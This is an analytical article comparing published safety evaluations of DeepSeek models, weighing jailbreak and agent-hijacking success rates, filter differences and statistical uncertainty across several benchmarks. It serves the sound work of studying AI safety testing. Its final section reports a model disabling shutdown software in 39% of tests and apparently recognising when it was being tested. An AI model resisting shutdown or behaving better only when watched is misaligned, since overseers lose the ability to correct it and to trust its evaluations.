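CAISI has a good reason to change its attacks. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep evolving because real attackers do. In the competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack on each. Attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was less likely. If CAISI had kept only attacks developed against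 R1, a later model might have resisted them and still failed against newer ones.

The cost of changing the attacks is that nobody can tell whether a new score reflects the model or the test. CAISI has a partial solution to this problem for capability. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to put models on a common scale even when some of the benchmarks change. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

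p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's version of this scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a 95% margin of 28 points. Neither 2026 report uses the method for safety. CAISI could treat each harmful request as a task and the model's tendency to comply as θ, but the method could not score a model that complied with every request, because no finite θ fits that result. Running V3.1 and R1-0528 on the 2026 tests would be simpler, since their weights are still available.

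### Filters on the US models but not on DeepSeek's

In the July 2026 safety tests, CAISI left on the US companies' service safeguards, including classifiers that block certain topics, but ran DeepSeek V4 without any. This matches how the public can use the models, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are available only through services with safeguards, while anyone can download V4 and run it with no filter.

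However, this comparison is between protected US services and unprotected DeepSeek weights, and a headline about the gap between US and Chinese models would need to specify that. The gap doesn't show how much safer the US models' weights are, because a classifier may have stopped some of the attacks. It also doesn't compare the companies' services, because DeepSeek's API may have filters that CAISI's copy of V4 lacked. DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without its filter show how much a filter can change the results. CAISI warns that tests through DeepSeek's API "may lead to different results", especially "for security and safeguards evaluations".

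In the 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss may be a fairer comparison for DeepSeek's models because people can also run it without a service filter. If the 5% to 12% range that Ticong reports for US models includes gpt-oss, at least one open-weight model resisted the jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek's, and filters can't explain the whole gap. However, Hartford claims that gpt-oss-120b is very easy to jailbreak, though he gives no test results. The separate rate for gpt-oss is more informative here than the US average of 8%.

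This mismatch does not affect comparisons between DeepSeek versions, as long as CAISI runs every version without a filter.

Results from unfiltered weights also understate the risk in one respect, because people who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals, for example through abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse such a model.

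### V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1 in FlagEval

The clearest evidence of improvement between later releases comes from *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which tested V3-0324, R1-0528 and both modes of V3.1. It used 120 plain harmful requests, 20 in each of six categories, and 96 jailbreak prompts. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes, shown in brackets.

| Model | Reasons first? | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
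|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | No | 30.8% (37) | 66.7% (64) |
| V3.1, non-thinking | No | 28.3% (34) | 34.4% (33) |
| R1-0528 | Yes | 30.0% (36) | 39.6% (38) |
| V3.1, thinking | Yes | 26.7% (32) | 25.0% (24) |

Without reasoning, the jailbreak success rate fell by 32 points from V3-0324 to V3.1. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from about 19 to 46 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With reasoning, the rate fell by about 15 points from R1-0528 to V3.1. The interval for this fall runs from about 1 to 28 points, so the evidence for a real fall is much weaker.

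The models barely differed on plain requests. The largest gap was five requests out of 120, well within the range of chance. Results in individual categories moved in both directions. Between V3-0324 and V3.1 in non-thinking mode, the success rate fell from 75% to 45% for cybercrime but rose from 35% to 55% for misinformation. With 20 requests per category, these are changes of six and four requests, and chance could account for either.

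Ignoring the modes could also give a misleading picture of reasoning. Within V3.1, where the weights are the same in both modes, thinking lowered the jailbreak rate by only nine points, and the interval includes zero. R1-0528 did much better than V3-0324 on jailbreaks, but differences in training, rather than reasoning, could account for much of the gap between these older models.

How the testers chose their jailbreaks could also affect the trend. They generated a pool of candidate attacks and filtered it in two stages down to 96. If a filter kept attacks that had worked on an older DeepSeek model, it would have made that model look worse than V3.1. The attacks were not equally effective on all models. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking complied with none, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus complied with two.

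FlagEval found V3.1 safer than R1-0528, while NIST found the opposite. Both could be correct. NIST's jailbreak results were close to the maximum, so the real gap may have been tiny, and its hijacking test measured a different weakness. NIST may also have run V3.1 in non-thinking mode. In that mode, FlagEval found it only five points better than R1-0528, a gap that chance could explain.

### V3.2 and its connection to V4

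Few evaluations cover V3.2. CAISI published its 2025 evaluation two months before V3.2 was released, and the July 2026 comparison used V4. Two other studies include V3.2, but neither tests it alongside V3.1.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared V3.2 with its variant V3.2-Speciale. The gap was very large:

| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

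V3.2-Speciale's rate under jailbreaks was 36 points higher than V3.2's, a larger gap than FlagEval found between V3-0324 and V3.1. A table that listed either result under "V3.2" could therefore reverse the apparent trend. *ForesightSafety Bench* suggests that Speciale may have structural defects in its safety mechanisms. The gap could also have arisen because the two models ran on different services. DeepSeek withdrew its Speciale endpoint on 15 December 2025, so testers who ran the model after that date must have used another host or the weights. They could still have reached V3.2 through DeepSeek's API, with its default checks.

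FlagEval's 28.3% for V3.1 and *ForesightSafety Bench*'s 0.33% for V3.2 come from tests that used different requests, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests in one release. Most of the frontier models in *ForesightSafety Bench* gave very few harmful answers without an attack, and a model at V3.1's level might have scored close to zero there too.

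The comparison between V3.2 and V4-Pro comes from *LITMUS* (2026), which tests whether attackers can make AI agents take harmful actions in real operating systems. Its total attack success rate for V3.2 was 71.5%, with a spread of 3.2 points. The category results are consistent with 117 tasks run three times each, and averaging them, weighted by the number of tasks, gives exactly the same total for V3.2. The same calculation gives about 69.8% for V4-Pro, or 245 successful attacks in 351 runs, compared with 251 for V3.2.

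A difference of six runs is no evidence that V4-Pro is safer or less safe. V4-Pro did worse in two categories and better in three. Its largest improvement, 13 points, came in a category with only ten tasks, where attackers succeeded in 25 of 30 runs instead of 29. The rates were not at the ceiling, so the test could have shown a large improvement. The result fits the *Security Stress Test* finding that a jailbreak for V3.2 also worked on V4-Pro. Both results concern the April preview of V4-Pro, so they can't rule out an improvement in the general release.

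### V4 under different kinds of attack

Some jailbreaks make V4-Pro look safer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures each system's "resilience gap", its rate of unsafe responses under attack minus its rate on the same requests without an attack. The gap averaged 7.57 points across all systems, but V4-Pro's was negative. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2, whose answers to malicious cyber requests tended to contain less relevant detail under the best jailbreak than without one.

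A negative gap is compatible with FAR.AI's success rates of 98% to 100% against V4-Pro. MLCommons averaged the effect of a whole set of attacks, and weak attacks can lower that average if they confuse the model or alert it to a harmful request. FAR.AI reported individual attacks that worked. An attacker would use an attack that works, so a negative average gives little reassurance, though it may reflect the results casual users get when they copy jailbreaks at random.

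The benchmark's average gap for systems that take and produce text fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cautions against treating this fall as direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, requests, attacks and evaluators all changed. The same caution applies to comparing V4-Pro's result with an older DeepSeek model's result from version 0.5.

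### V4.1-Flash-1017 and shutdown tests

The most recent comparison between versions measures how agents behave while carrying out tasks, not whether they answer harmful requests. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash-1017. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the improvements as substantial. Fangcun said it had received no money, free computing resources or special access from DeepSeek.

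Neither article gives the earlier models' scores or specifies which V4 models Fangcun used. If it used V4-Pro, the comparison mixes a change of version with a change of product line. Fangcun tested through DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release V4.1-Flash-1017 until the 17th. Earlier tests must have used other models, perhaps the V4 systems in the comparison. But if Fangcun used the name deepseek-flash throughout, its results from before the 17th came from V4.1-Flash.

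The same model's results can vary widely with its instructions. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, their scores will improve even if their behaviour in ordinary use does not. Testers could check for this by comparing how often each version mentions being tested in its reasoning, and by scoring runs with and without such mentions separately.
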